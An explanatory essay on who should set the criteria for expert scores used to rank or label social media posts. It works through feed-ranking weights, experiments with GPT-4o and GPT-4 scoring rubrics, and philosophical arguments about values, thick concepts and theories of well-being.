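# Who Should Set the Criteria for Expert Scores of Online Content, and Whose Values They Carry

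## What an expert score is and why its criteria are a choice

An expert score is a number that rates an online post or its source against a stated criterion, such as how constructive a comment is or how much it adds to readers' well-being. Specialists either assign the number themselves or write instructions for a language model to assign it. Researchers have built such scores, and some social media feeds now use them, mainly to offset the tendency of platforms' software to promote whatever draws a reaction. But somebody has to choose the criterion, and readers may not share the values behind that choice.

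### How a feed ranks posts

A feed is the list of posts a user sees on opening a social media app, in an order software chooses for them. In *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, DiResta and Kramer (2026) describe the usual three stages of building one. Their example is MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky with settings that users can see and change. The software first gathers a few dozen candidates from millions of posts. In one published screenshot of the settings, MySky draws 30% of the candidates from accounts the user follows, 20% from posts those accounts liked, and the rest from familiar authors, familiar topics and popular posts. The software then ranks the candidates and finally makes adjustments, for instance to keep one author from filling the screen.

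Most of the dispute over expert scores concerns the ranking stage. For each candidate, statistical models estimate how likely this particular user is to like the post, reply to it, share it or report it. Platforms call such actions engagement, and they usually count viewing time as well. The software multiplies each estimate by a weight, which fixes how much that action counts, and adds up the results:

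score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. They found that the core of a ranking system is typically a sum of this kind, though the full system often has hundreds more terms.

X, formerly Twitter, published its weights in August 2026. Social Media Today reported that a like counted for 0.5 points, a repost for 1, a reply for about 5 and copying a post's link for about 20, while a report counted for −234. The company revises these numbers often. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's log of changes to X's public code, a like counted for 0.708 points by December, and the penalty for "not interested" had grown from about 43 points to about 56.

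A small example shows the August weights at work. Two posts compete for the top of one user's feed; the probabilities are invented.

| | Report on a repaired playground | Jibe at the town council |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like (weight 0.5) | 10% | 4% |
| Chance of a reply (weight 5) | 1% | 5% |
| Chance of a report (weight −234) | 0% | 0.02% |
| Total | 0.100 | 0.223 |

The jibe ranks first, even though the user is more than twice as likely to like the other post. The user is more likely to reply to the jibe, and X gave a reply ten times the weight of a like.

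### Where an expert score comes in

An expert score can be added to the ranking as one more term in the sum. It is an example of what Cunningham and colleagues call a quality metric, a score that rates an item as better or worse regardless of who is viewing it. Facebook, YouTube and Google have long used quality metrics of their own. Unlike the estimated chance of a like, which varies by user, a post's expert score is the same for everyone, including users who reject the criterion.

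Suppose specialists rate constructiveness from 0 to 1, and give the playground report 0.8 and the jibe 0.2. If the platform gives their score a weight of 0.1, the totals become 0.180 and 0.243, and the jibe still leads. At a weight of 0.3, they become 0.340 and 0.283, and the report leads. The posts and ratings are the same in both cases, so whoever sets the weight has as much say over the feed as whoever wrote the criterion, and they may be different people.

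In MySky, the user chooses, using a panel with one slider for "Engaging" and another for "Constructive". The published screenshot shows both at 0.50. In a field experiment on Bluesky that Northwestern University (2026) described, the researchers chose instead. They randomly assigned users to one of three feeds for eight weeks. One feed pushed down very frequent posters and toxic posts and made users more likely to see constructive dialogue.

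A platform can also show the score without changing the ranking. In *Beyond Likes*, Wu and Zhao (2025) tested an "Expert Score" from 0 to 10 that could appear beside a "Peer Score" for popularity. They took the idea from Rotten Tomatoes, which shows critics' and audience scores for films side by side. The comparison suits displayed scores, because filmgoers can see where the critics and the audience differ and choose to ignore the critics. It suits ranking much less well, because when a platform ranks content partly by expert scores and shows only the resulting order, users can't see what the experts marked down.

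### Why no feed is free of values

One might object at this point that platforms should leave experts out of it and keep their feeds neutral. The best-known reply comes from Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, in *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms* (2023), a commentary by a group based mostly at Stanford University. By values they mean beliefs about desirable end states, and they hold that every feed already embeds some. Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

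1. Nobody can read everything, so a feed must put some posts ahead of others.
2. Any rule for doing this treats some posts, or some reactions to posts, as better than others.
3. The designers could have used a different rule.
4. To treat one thing as better than another, when one could have done otherwise, is to act on a value.
5. Therefore every feed embeds values, whether or not its designers had any in mind.

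A feed that shows the newest posts first favours some people over others, even though it does not seem to rate anything. DiResta and Kramer point out that it makes whoever posts most often the most prominent. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which switching to chronological order raised the share of views that went to untrustworthy content by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. (The ordinary feeds in that comparison already included some quality terms, so the result does not show that ranking by engagement alone would do better.) Ravi Iyer, who worked on these problems at Meta, told Hendrix (2024) in the interview *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*: "Not making a choice is still a choice." A designer may well think that newest-first is the fairest rule, but that is still a view about fairness.

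Bernstein and colleagues also argue that today's feeds mostly serve the individual user's agency, enjoyment and stimulation. Their reasons are that ranking is based on individual users' reactions, and that engineers judge changes to the ranking chiefly by how many people open the app each day or month and how often. Both the reactions and these counts measure what individuals do rather than how a post affects a community or a country.

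This argument had no measurement behind it in 2023, but Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) later supplied one in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*. They had a language model label the posts in participants' own X feeds using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which range from pleasure and achievement to caring and tradition. They then added up the labels, giving more weight to posts near the top of the feed. Values with a personal focus averaged 4.14 on this measure, and values with a social focus averaged 1.55. Hedonism (8.86) and stimulation (7.13) scored highest. These results fit the argument, but the team had no unranked feed to compare with X's ranked one, so part of the difference may simply reflect what people post.

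Another study, described in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), surveyed 715 X users about their values and compared the posts from accounts they followed with the feed that X's algorithm chose for them. Posts at odds with a user's stated values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts in line with them. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) gives the likely reason: people often reply to posts that anger them, and replies, though only 6.8% of interactions, had an outsized effect on what X showed next. The study was observational, and its data date from the autumn of 2024. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said in August 2026 that the company had since changed how it treats replies and had cut such posts by an order of magnitude.

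This second result complicates the claim about individual values. A feed that learns from angry replies stimulates its user, but it is odd to say that it serves their enjoyment, and odder still to say that it serves their agency. Bernstein and colleagues had noted that people can be drawn to content that conflicts with their values. So engagement ranking may well favour values of a personal kind without favouring the ones the user holds.

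The general argument is enough to reject the complaint that an expert score brings values into a place that had none, but it does not show that any particular score is a good idea. A critic still has a better complaint, which is that engagement at least starts from what users themselves do, while an expert score starts from what somebody else thinks of the post. Jonathan Stray, who helped make MySky and is one of Cunningham's co-authors, grants part of this in the Hendrix interview. He says that someone who returns to a product for months or years is presumably getting something out of it.

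Engagement ranking and expert scoring do differ, but less than it appears, because engagement ranking combines users' conduct with the company's judgement. Users act, but the company decides which of their acts count and for how much. Users of X, for example, did not choose to make a copied link worth forty likes. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* reported that the company was developing models to better predict viewing time and completed reading, which would change what the feed rewards even if what users want stayed the same. An expert score adds a term that does not depend on the individual user's conduct, and that term needs its own justification.

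### Who decides, and two questions that are easily confused with it

If every feed embeds values, somebody has chosen them or let them in by accident. Bernstein and colleagues ask a question that later work has kept returning to: "who gets to decide which values are included?" They ask whether a single chief executive should decide for a whole platform, and how to resolve differences in a pluralistic society. Pluralism here means the lasting disagreement of reasonable people about what makes a life or a society go well, though the word can also mean the view that institutions ought to respect that disagreement. They suggest some combination of democratic participation, a bill of rights and user controls, but do not work out an answer. In Stanford HAI's *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (2023), a summary for general readers, the same group says that making the values explicit, so that people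 can deliberate over them, is an important first step.

Researchers often describe the content they want to promote as prosocial, meaning that it benefits others or improves relations between people. Hardly anyone opposes that in general, so the word can hide disagreement about which posts qualify. Bernstein and colleagues mention TikTok's wish to be "the last happy corner of the internet", which can mean showing less politics, while someone whose criterion is a healthy democracy might want to show more. They also cite the philosopher Nancy Fraser's argument that marginalized groups lack equal access to public debate and need their own spaces to gather and find a voice. Ranking by engagement can help such groups form by connecting like-minded people, but it can also give their harassers an audience. Two people who both care about democracy could therefore disagree about whether the same feed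 needs correcting.

Disputes of this sort tend to run three questions together:

- **Is the criterion right?** This asks whether constructiveness, say, is a good thing to reward in posts, and whether it matters more than humour or candour.
- **Who has the standing to choose it?** This is the question of legitimacy, the standing to make a decision for others as distinct from making it correctly. A passer-by who marks a pupil's essay may judge it perfectly and still has no business awarding the grade. The charge of paternalism, of steering people for their own good without their agreement, arises here as well.
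- **Does the score measure the criterion accurately?** A post can be constructive and get a low number, or the reverse.

Researchers can test a score's accuracy by experiment, but whether its criteria are right has to be argued, with some help from evidence about their effects. Standing to set the criteria depends on how that decision was made and on what the people subject to it could accept.

An example from Bernstein and colleagues shows how the answers can differ. To score posts for "support for partisan violence", researchers gave a language model a rubric, which is a set of written instructions for turning a criterion into a number. The rubric's three factors are support for such violence, partisan name-calling, and emotion or exaggeration. A post with none of these gets a 1, a post with name-calling or emotion but no support for violence gets a 2, and a post with all three gets a 3.

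This criterion is about as safe a choice as any, since few people want a feed to promote political violence, but the way it is measured is less sound. Taken literally, the rubric has no score for a calm, courteous message that recommends threatening one's opponents, because a 3 also requires name-calling and emotion. An excited but harmless post about a rally gets a 2. Bernstein and colleagues report that the model accurately reproduced expert annotators' ratings across the set of measures that includes this one. That comparison is useful for checking whether the model follows the experts, but it cannot reveal a fault that both share.

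The rubric could be fixed so that the score used a sound criterion and measured it accurately. Even then, a platform that applied the score to everyone's feed should explain to its users why its staff, or the researchers they hired, should decide how far down to rank such posts.

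## How one expert score was built and tested

Wu and Zhao's Expert Score is a good one to examine because they published its full instructions, several scored comments and an experiment on how people respond to it. The top score, 10, means very strong agreement with prosocial values. The two researchers made most of the decisions needed to turn that idea into a number and left the rest to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI.

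### From three theories to one number

Wu and Zhao decided what makes a comment good using three frameworks from positive psychology, the study of what makes people's lives go well. For individual well-being, they used PERMA, which divides a flourishing life into positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, along with the Satisfaction with Life scale, which measures how people judge their lives as a whole. For good use of social media, they relied mainly on the Digital Flourishing Scale, which covers authentic self-disclosure, civil participation, positive social comparison, connectedness and self-control. For character, they used a catalogue of 24 strengths, including kindness, curiosity, bravery, fairness, humour and spirituality.

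The score could have been built on other foundations. Someone who cared most about an informed public might have started from accuracy or the quality of a comment's reasoning, and would have produced a different score under the same name. Positive psychology also has its critics, but even a reader who accepts all three frameworks could object to basing the score on them.

Psychologists devised these tools to describe people, not comments. Wu and Zhao justify applying them to comments by citing research in which computers predicted people's well-being and character strengths from the language of their posts. That research supports conclusions about whoever wrote a post, but it does not show that the post benefits its readers. A man who announces his third promotion in two years may be satisfied with his life, but his announcement may leave most of his readers less satisfied with their own.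 In the instructions for judging social media benefits, the researchers do not separate a comment's effects from what it reveals about its writer, because they tell GPT-4o to consider what a comment might "contribute to or reflect".

The instructions open by describing GPT-4o as an expert in positive psychology. It must score each framework from 0 to 10 with a brief explanation, add any other thoughts about well-being that seem relevant, and then "integrate" the scores into a single number. Wu and Zhao mention that a platform could adjust the weightings to suit its own norms, but their instructions contain no weightings, so GPT-4o determines how much each framework counts.

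For example, suppose a wry comment gets 2 for well-being, 3 for social media use and 7 for character. If the three count equally, the composite is 4. If character counts for half and the others for a quarter each, it is 4.75. GPT-4o could give either score, or another one, and could weigh the three differently for the next comment. It explains each final score in prose, but it doesn't provide a formula that anyone could check or dispute. X's published weights may be crude, but a critic can at least argue that the weight for replies is too high.

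The printed instructions also end oddly. In defining the final score, Wu and Zhao tell GPT-4o to rate the comment's "potential popularity" from 0 (lowest) to 10 (highest), though everywhere else they present the score as a measure of prosocial value and a counterweight to popularity. The line may be a slip, and GPT-4o probably followed the long passages of psychology above it, since the reasons the paper gives for particular scores concern civic engagement and kindness. Comments with high Expert Scores do tend to be unpopular, but this can't confirm that explanation because the researchers selected comments on which the two scores disagreed. Correcting the line and scoring the same comments again would show how many scores change.

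### What the score does to sarcasm and anger

Wu and Zhao print four Reddit comments on whether there is huge waste in government spending. Beside each comment's Expert Score, they give a Peer Score, which measures popularity. They calculated the Peer Score by subtracting downvotes from upvotes and rescaling the result to run from 0 to 10 within each discussion.

| Comment, in brief | Peer Score | Expert Score |
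|---|---|---|
| Praises another comment and calls for more money for the GAO (Congress's auditors) and tougher action on corruption | 4 | 7 |
| Proposes studying what works in practice and building a mixed public and private system | 5 | 7 |
| Complains about "low-effort" anti-government spam and takes a swipe at whoever posted it | 9 | 3 |
| Mocks someone, with feigned astonishment, for not knowing that there is only one government | 8 | 2 |

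The researchers attribute the 3 to the comment's sarcastic tone, its lack of a constructive contribution, its shortage of positive emotion and kindness, and its failure to support or connect people. Their instructions contain no rule against sarcasm, but nearly everything on the list is warm, cooperative or uplifting, and a sarcastic comment has little of that. The mocking comment is a harder case because the catalogue of strengths includes humour, defined partly as "liking to laugh and tease", so the joke should raise the score. But humour is only one of 24 strengths in one of three frameworks, and GPT-4o gave the comment a 2.

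None of the four comments is angry in earnest, but the instructions allow a reasonable guess at how an angry one would fare. Compare two invented remarks about a town council:

- "They lost two million of our money and not one person has been sacked. Disgraceful."
- "It might be worth exploring together how the shortfall arose and what we can all learn from it."

The angry remark contains more information and is clearer about who should answer for the loss. It might gain a little for bravery, fairness or honesty. The mild one would probably do better on positive emotion, civil participation, connectedness and kindness, and so score higher overall. If so, the score favours people who can express a grievance pleasantly over people who can't or don't want to, even when the grievance is the same.

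Truth also plays little part in the score. Honesty and good judgement are among the 24 strengths, but GPT-4o gets no instruction to consider whether a comment's claims are correct.

A site that wants discussion may still reasonably mark sarcasm down and prefer proposals, because a jibe gives other people little to build on. That reasoning supports a score for warmth and constructiveness, and it would be fairer to call the score that. Wu and Zhao say that their goal was not to prescribe a universal definition of good content, but in their results they describe the comments with higher Expert Scores as having higher "normative quality", which is a much larger claim than saying that GPT-4o found them warmer.

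### What people did when they saw the score

In the experiment, Wu and Zhao used eight contested questions on subjects such as immigration, military spending and green policies. For each question they chose four real Reddit comments, two with high Peer Scores and low Expert Scores and two with the reverse. They recruited 546 people in the United States through Prolific, a service that finds participants for research, and kept the 496 who passed an attention check. Each participant answered four of the questions and saw different information with each: no scores, Peer Scores only, Expert Scores only, or both. For each question, they picked the comment they would most like to post.

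| Scores shown | Share choosing a comment favoured by the Expert Score | Average Peer Score of the chosen comment | Average Expert Score of the chosen comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 5.01 | 5.64 |
| Popularity only | 50.9% | 5.99 | 4.91 |
| Expert only | 83.5% | 4.31 | 6.31 |
| Both | 68.5% | 5.12 | 5.72 |

Two of the four comments were expert-favoured, so picking at random would have produced an expert-favoured choice 50% of the time. With no scores shown, about two-thirds of participants preferred the comments that GPT-4o preferred. Showing popularity lowered that share by 16.3 percentage points, and showing the Expert Score alone raised it by the same amount.

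When both scores were shown, the share was 68.5%, statistically indistinguishable from the 67.2% with no scores. The Expert Score therefore cancelled the effect of showing popularity but did nothing more. Wu and Zhao call the result somewhat counterintuitive and suggest that conflicting scores confused some participants or led them to ignore both. That may be so, but the result would also be the same if the two scores influenced people roughly equally in opposite directions.

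In this experiment, hiding the popularity scores worked as well as adding an Expert Score beside them at getting people to choose the comments that GPT-4o rates highly. Hiding them would also spare a platform from having to decide what a good comment is. The argument for adding the Expert Score is stronger where a platform insists on showing likes, and Wu and Zhao take popularity scores alone as the baseline they want to improve on.

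Even for that comparison, one reported figure is wrong. In their May 2025 text, Wu and Zhao give the difference between showing both scores and showing popularity alone as 0.326, but their own proportions give 0.685 − 0.509 = 0.176. They seem to have copied the difference between the expert-only and popularity-only shares (0.835 − 0.509 = 0.326) into both the introduction and the table. Their conclusion still holds, because with 496 choices in each condition the standard error of the difference is about 0.03, and 0.176 is nearly six times that. But the effect of adding an Expert Score to a popularity score is only a little over half as large as they report.

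The abstract of Wu and Zhao's September 2025 revision, co-authored with John Canny, contains no numbers, so it doesn't show whether they have noticed the error. It omits the earlier abstract's claim that adding expert scores to popularity scores brings choices closer to the experts' assessments and contributes to a less toxic community. The experiment didn't support the part about toxicity, because it recorded only which comments people picked and those comments' scores.

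The design limits the findings in other ways. Participants chose comments to post, which is different from choosing what to read. The comments were ready-made, so nobody had to write anything or deal with replies. The two scores also conflicted for every comment. On a real site, many comments would score well or badly on both measures, and an Expert Score would then make less difference to anyone's choice.

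### What the word "expert" may have done

Wu and Zhao told participants only that the score reflected an expert evaluation, but it came from GPT-4o, which they had instructed to act as an expert. To keep the display simple and unobtrusive, they gave no names or qualifications and did not show GPT-4o's explanations. They describe no check of the scores against the judgement of actual psychologists.

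The researchers infer that even a minimal mention of expertise can carry enough authority to change what people choose. This is plausible, but the experiment can't show how much of the 16-point rise came from the word "expert". To measure that, they would have needed a group who saw the same numbers under a plainer name, such as "AI rating". Another group could have seen random numbers labelled "Expert Score". If those had changed people's choices just as much, the psychology behind the real scores would have contributed nothing to the effect. Participants had also just gone through an introduction to the scoring systems and answered questions on their instructions, so some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see.

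The experiment also used the Expert Score itself to measure success. When Wu and Zhao report that participants shifted towards better comments, they mean comments that GPT-4o rated higher. People become more likely to choose a comment when they see a high number beside it, but the same would be true if the number stood for patriotism or piety. The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer this criterion to another.

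Wu and Zhao rightly warn that the persuasive power of an expert label is open to misuse, and that users might come to see the source as ideologically biased. Their proposed remedies are less reassuring. They suggest displaying the Expert Score more prominently, through colour or size, and adding short explanations such as "Experts rated this highly for constructive suggestions and active civic participation". Such an explanation would help users by naming the criterion, but it would be false unless the platform had experts do the rating.

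### How the weight decides the order

Wu and Zhao only displayed their score, but a platform could rank comments with it. Suppose it combined the two scores as follows, with a weight w between 0 and 1:

ranking score = (1 − w) × Peer Score + w × Expert Score

At w = 0 only popularity counts, and at w = 1 only the Expert Score does. The table applies this rule to the four comments about government waste.

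| Comment (Peer Score, Expert Score) | w = 0 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.75 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint about spam (9, 3) | 9 | 7.5 | 6 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Joke about one government (8, 2) | 8 | 6.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Study what works (5, 7) | 5 | 5.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 7 |
| Fund the auditors (4, 7) | 4 | 4.75 | 5.5 | 6.25 | 7 |

The complaint about spam ranks above the proposal to study what works when w is below 0.5, ties with it at 0.5, and ranks below it at higher values. In general, a comment that leads by a points on popularity and trails by b points on the Expert Score falls behind once w exceeds a / (a + b). Here both gaps are 4 points, so the threshold is 4 / 8 = 0.5.

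For these comments, nearly all the change in order happens within a narrow range of weights. The two sarcastic comments rank highest when w is below 0.375, and the two constructive ones rank highest when it is above about 0.556. Moving the weight from 0.35 to 0.6 would therefore replace the sarcastic comments at the top with the constructive ones, even if the psychology behind the score stayed the same. Moving it from 0.6 to 1 would hardly change the order.

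Whether a weight of 0.5 gives the two scores equal influence depends on how far apart the numbers on each scale lie, which is also somebody's choice. If the platform rescaled popularity so that every gap shrank by half, the complaint's lead of 4 points would become 2, and the threshold would fall to 2 / (2 + 4), or about 0.33. At an unchanged weight of 0.4, the proposal would now rank above the complaint. Whoever sets the scales therefore influences the order, as does whoever sets the weight.

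### An earlier recipe, and what agreement with experts can show

Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) had earlier written down far more of the judgement than Wu and Zhao, who left much of it to GPT-4o. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, they began with a political science survey scale that measures anti-democratic attitudes. The scale has eight parts, including dislike of the other party's supporters, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence. They produced eight rubrics from it, including the partisan violence rubric discussed earlier.

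The survey scale, like those in positive psychology, measures people. Jia and colleagues acknowledged this and rated each post by how far it would promote the attitude in its audience. Two members of the team, acting as the expert annotators, turned each part of the scale into written rules for giving a post 1, 2 or 3. The eight ratings add up to between 8 and 24, and posts with higher totals go lower in the feed. Each part has the same fixed weight, so a critic can work out exactly how a post would score.

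While drafting the rules, the annotators introduced a factor called "emotion or exaggeration", which ended up in all eight rubrics. On six of them, it is enough by itself to raise a post from 1 to 2. If the rules were applied literally, an invented post thanking "the most amazing poll workers in the entire universe" would get 2s on those six rubrics and at least 1 on each of the other two, for a total of at least 14. A calm, polite proposal to close polling stations in areas that vote for the other party would get a 2 for discussing a controversial issue from a political standpoint. The rules for undemocratic practices have the same gap as those for partisan violence and provide no rating for the proposal. If a rater gave it a 3 anyway, and 1s on the other six rubrics, its total would be 11. Because higher totals lower a post's rank, the thank-you post would rank below the proposal.

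Jia and colleagues then gave the rules to GPT-4, a predecessor of GPT-4o, and compared its ratings of 200 political Facebook posts with the annotators'. The total scores matched well, with a rank correlation of 0.75 and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78. Alpha measures agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. A comparison like this is the third step in Bernstein and colleagues' general method, which is to find a measure from social science, turn it into a model, test the model against human annotations, and build it into the feed.

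These figures show that GPT-4 can stand in for the annotators, but not that the annotators were rewarding the right thing. If the two had instead seen emotion as a sign of healthy involvement in politics and written the rules to reward it, a capable model could have followed those rules just as faithfully and reached the same 0.75, so that figure is no evidence for either set of criteria. Nor is the high agreement between the two annotators (an alpha of 0.895), since they wrote the rules together and raters from outside the team might disagree with both.

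The test gave an odd result for one of the eight parts, support for undemocratic practices. Agreement between GPT-4 and the annotators was slightly worse than chance, with an alpha of −0.093. The annotators had given 99% of the posts a 1, but GPT-4 matched them on only 72.5%, so it must have rated more than fifty of those posts higher than 1. Jia and colleagues attribute the poor result to the rarity of such content, which made the model hard to calibrate.

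Another explanation is that GPT-4 followed the written rule, which gives a 2 for emotion alone, while the annotators used common sense. Support for undemocratic candidates was just as rare, but its rule does not give a 2 for emotion alone, and there GPT-4 matched the annotators on 97.5% of posts. If this explanation is right, GPT-4 scored lower because it followed its instructions, and the disagreement revealed a fault in the rubric. If the annotators had applied their own rule consistently, agreement would have been higher and the test would not have revealed the fault.

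Evidence about the criterion itself has to come from outside the ratings, and Jia and colleagues went further than Wu and Zhao in collecting it. They randomly assigned 1,380 American supporters of the two main parties to different versions of a political feed, or to no feed, and then asked how they felt towards the other party. On a scale from 0 to 100, where higher means more hostile, the average was 78.7 after a feed ranked by engagement and 73.3 after one that used the annotators' ratings to move anti-democratic posts down. A smaller experiment with 558 people found almost the same reduction when GPT-4 supplied the ratings. These results are evidence that the score does more than reproduce its makers' opinions.

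But a feed that showed the newest posts first, with no expert score, produced an average of 73.6, negligibly different from 73.3. People who saw no feed averaged 70.1. As in the experiment by Wu and Zhao, the expert score offset the effects of a popularity signal but did no better than leaving the signal out. Jia and colleagues reach the same conclusion and suggest that engagement ranking may be the main danger.

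The feeds also had no effect on participants' support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept a lost election. The researchers note that earlier work had found this attitude harder to shift in a short study than dislike of the other party. So far, the results support using the score to undo some of the hostility that engagement ranking adds. A platform that wanted to use it to protect democracy would need further evidence, because support for undemocratic practices is the attitude that bears most directly on democracy.

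## Whether expertise can settle what counts as good content

The experiments by Jia and colleagues show what specialists can contribute to a score. They found that moving anti-democratic posts down leaves people less hostile to the other party than engagement ranking does, which nobody could tell from their own feed. But a platform that acts on this finding must also believe that the drop in hostility is worth having. A voter who thinks the other party is trying to rig the next election could accept all of the study's results and still believe that hostility is the right response and that a calmer feed would dull it.

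### Words that describe and praise at once

This extra step is easy to miss because the names of most criteria both describe a post and praise it. Philosophers call such ideas thick concepts, a term from Bernard Williams's 1985 work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives cruel, tactful and selfish as examples, and contrasts them with thin concepts such as good and wrong, which evaluate something while describing very little of it. "Flourishing", "healthy" and "constructive" are also thick concepts.

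*Democratising Measurement* (Alexandrova and Fabian, 2022) uses a definition by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson with three conditions, all of which "constructive" meets. First, facts guide its use, since a rater can check whether a comment makes a proposal or answers somebody's point. Second, it supports conclusions about what to do, such as showing the comment to more people. Third, people's interests and values determine which comments count as constructive. A budget proposal, a correction and a well-timed joke have little in common except that each may help a discussion. What counts as helping depends on what one wants the discussion to achieve, so residents trying to remove a corrupt mayor may consider "Resign" the most constructive comment on the page.

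If values followed from facts, experts on the facts could settle what counts as good content. Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that some values do, using rudeness as her example. She held that anything that causes offence by showing a lack of respect is rude by definition, and that to call something rude is to condemn it. On this view, a rater who established that a post caused offence through disrespect would also have established that it was bad in at least one way.

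The usual reply, modelled on one by R. M. Hare, applies the same reasoning to "lewd", a word that many people reject. By that reasoning, an overt sexual display is lewd, and calling something lewd condemns it. Yet people can agree that a dance is an overt sexual display and see nothing wrong with it. Foot's defenders can answer that a word may still apply when someone refuses to use it, just as a dried plum is a prune even if someone won't call it one.

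A platform can leave open whether a disrespectful post about a minister is rude by definition, and whether rudeness is always a fault. Even if both are true, the fault may be small compared with what the post gets right, and no definition determines how many places a rude but accurate post should drop. Many philosophers go further and hold that a thick concept can be positive in one setting and negative in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts* uses rudeness as an example.

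### Findings that contain a value judgement

Thick concepts also appear in research findings. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?* (2018), Anna Alexandrova calls an empirical claim about a cause or correlation "mixed" if the definition of at least one of its terms presupposes a value judgement. That judgement may be moral, political, aesthetic or prudential (about what is good for the person concerned). One of her examples is the finding that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. Researchers can simply time a commute, but they must decide what well-being is before they can measure it.

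The decision can change the result. Kahneman and Deaton reported in 2010 that a high income improved people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being, so the answer to whether money made people better off depended on which of the two a researcher measured. (Kahneman later helped to revise the finding about emotions, but the example still shows how much can hang on a definition.)

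Alexandrova sees two dangers in mixed claims. Researchers may impose a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject, or they may fail to notice that they have made a value judgement. She recalls a British Treasury economist who insisted, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!"

Alexandrova traces one remedy to the philosopher Ernest Nagel, which is to state the value judgement as a condition. Researchers would find that a feed improves well-being *if* well-being is life satisfaction. Alexandrova objects that somebody still has to choose which definitions to test, and that testing them all is impossible, since some traditions identify well-being with knowledge of God or a meditative state. She also rejects leaving the choice to philosophers or voters while scientists stick to facts, because value judgements recur at every stage of a study and scientists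 learn something about values from their work. For example, psychologists came to regard attachment as crucial to children's well-being because they knew what happened to orphans in institutions.

Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, replies that a division of labour need not waste scientists' knowledge, because philosophers and voters who do their job properly will consult them. He also suggests that researchers could report how many people accept each definition. Peters seems right that a research paper can stay neutral by saying what follows if a given definition is accepted. A feed can't, because it has to put one post first. When a platform ranks posts by a score, it acts as though the definition behind that score were correct.

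Alexandrova proposes three safeguards. Researchers should state the values their measures presuppose and acknowledge the alternatives. They should also check whether the finding holds under rival views of well-being. If it does, the disagreement does no harm. If it doesn't, they should put the choice to a public deliberation that includes scholars, the researchers doing the measuring, the officials who will use the results, and a representative sample of the people affected.

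Wu and Zhao partly meet the first safeguard by naming the frameworks behind their Expert Score, but they do not compare the score with one based on a different view of well-being.

### One angry post under three theories

Philosophers usually divide theories of well-being into three kinds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well when people get what they want. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

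Suppose researchers know exactly how this invented post affects 100 readers: "My mother spent eleven hours on a hospital trolley the week the chief executive got his bonus. I'm furious and you should be too. The board meets on Thursday at six. Come and tell them." Each reader feels 3 points worse on a mood scale for two hours. Ten go to the meeting and feel 2 points better for two hours because they are among allies. Eighty care more about knowing how their hospital treats people than about having a pleasant evening, and the other twenty would prefer the pleasant evening.

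Jeremy Bentham, the best-known hedonist, measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration. On that basis, the readers together lose 3 × 2 × 100 = 600 units and gain 2 × 2 × 10 = 40, a net loss of 5.6 units each. The table converts this result and those of the other theories into scores out of 10. For the objective list, it uses PERMA, the five-part account of flourishing in Wu and Zhao's instructions. The encyclopedia links PERMA to objective-list theories. The ratings are invented, and the five parts count equally.

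| Theory | What the post does for its readers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Average loss of 5.6 units | 2 |
| Satisfied desires | 80 get what they want more, 20 don't | 8 |
| Objective list: PERMA | Positive emotion 1, engagement 6, relationships 5, meaning 7, accomplishment 4 | 4.6 |
| Objective list: knowledge replaces positive emotion | Knowledge 9, the rest unchanged | 6.2 |

The researchers agree about every effect of the post, but its score still ranges from 2 to 8. Even among people who accept an objective list, swapping one item on it adds 1.6 points. The post therefore fails Alexandrova's test of holding up under rival views. Other posts would pass. A post that reveals a stranger's address to an angry crowd would score badly on any of these theories, and a clear explanation of how to claim a benefit would probably score well on most. Experts can score such posts without first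 settling what well-being is.

Wu and Zhao's instructions also combine different theories of well-being, pairing PERMA with a scale of life satisfaction. According to a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, life satisfaction theories are a type of desire theory, about what people want for their lives as a whole. If so, a model that scores "individual well-being" has to weigh PERMA's objective list against a desire theory.

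The table includes only the post's effects on readers. Suppose that pressure on the board could shorten waits and spare 30 future patients 5 points of misery for eight hours each, a gain of 1,200 units. By the hedonist's arithmetic, the expected gain would outweigh the 560 units readers lose if the post had more than about a 47% chance of bringing this about. An expert on hospital boards might be able to estimate that chance. Whether a score for readers' well-being should include patients who never read the post is a different kind of question, and so is whether a feed should serve well-being at all. What is good for someone differs from what is morally good, and a daughter may be right to expose an injustice even if everyone who hears about it has a worse week.

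### Positive psychology and its critics

A platform that borrows measures from positive psychology also borrows the field's assumptions, so objections to the field matter here. One complaint is that it has not made clear what it studies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many researchers seem to assume that a life goes well to the extent that the person living it is contented with it, while Martin Seligman, a leader of the field, proposed PERMA as an alternative to happiness. Barbara Held, in *The Tyranny of the Positive Attitude in America* (2002), objected to a wider culture that makes people who feel bad also feel at fault for it. PERMA partly answers this objection because it includes meaning, which angry people can find in a campaign, but positive emotion is still one of its five parts.

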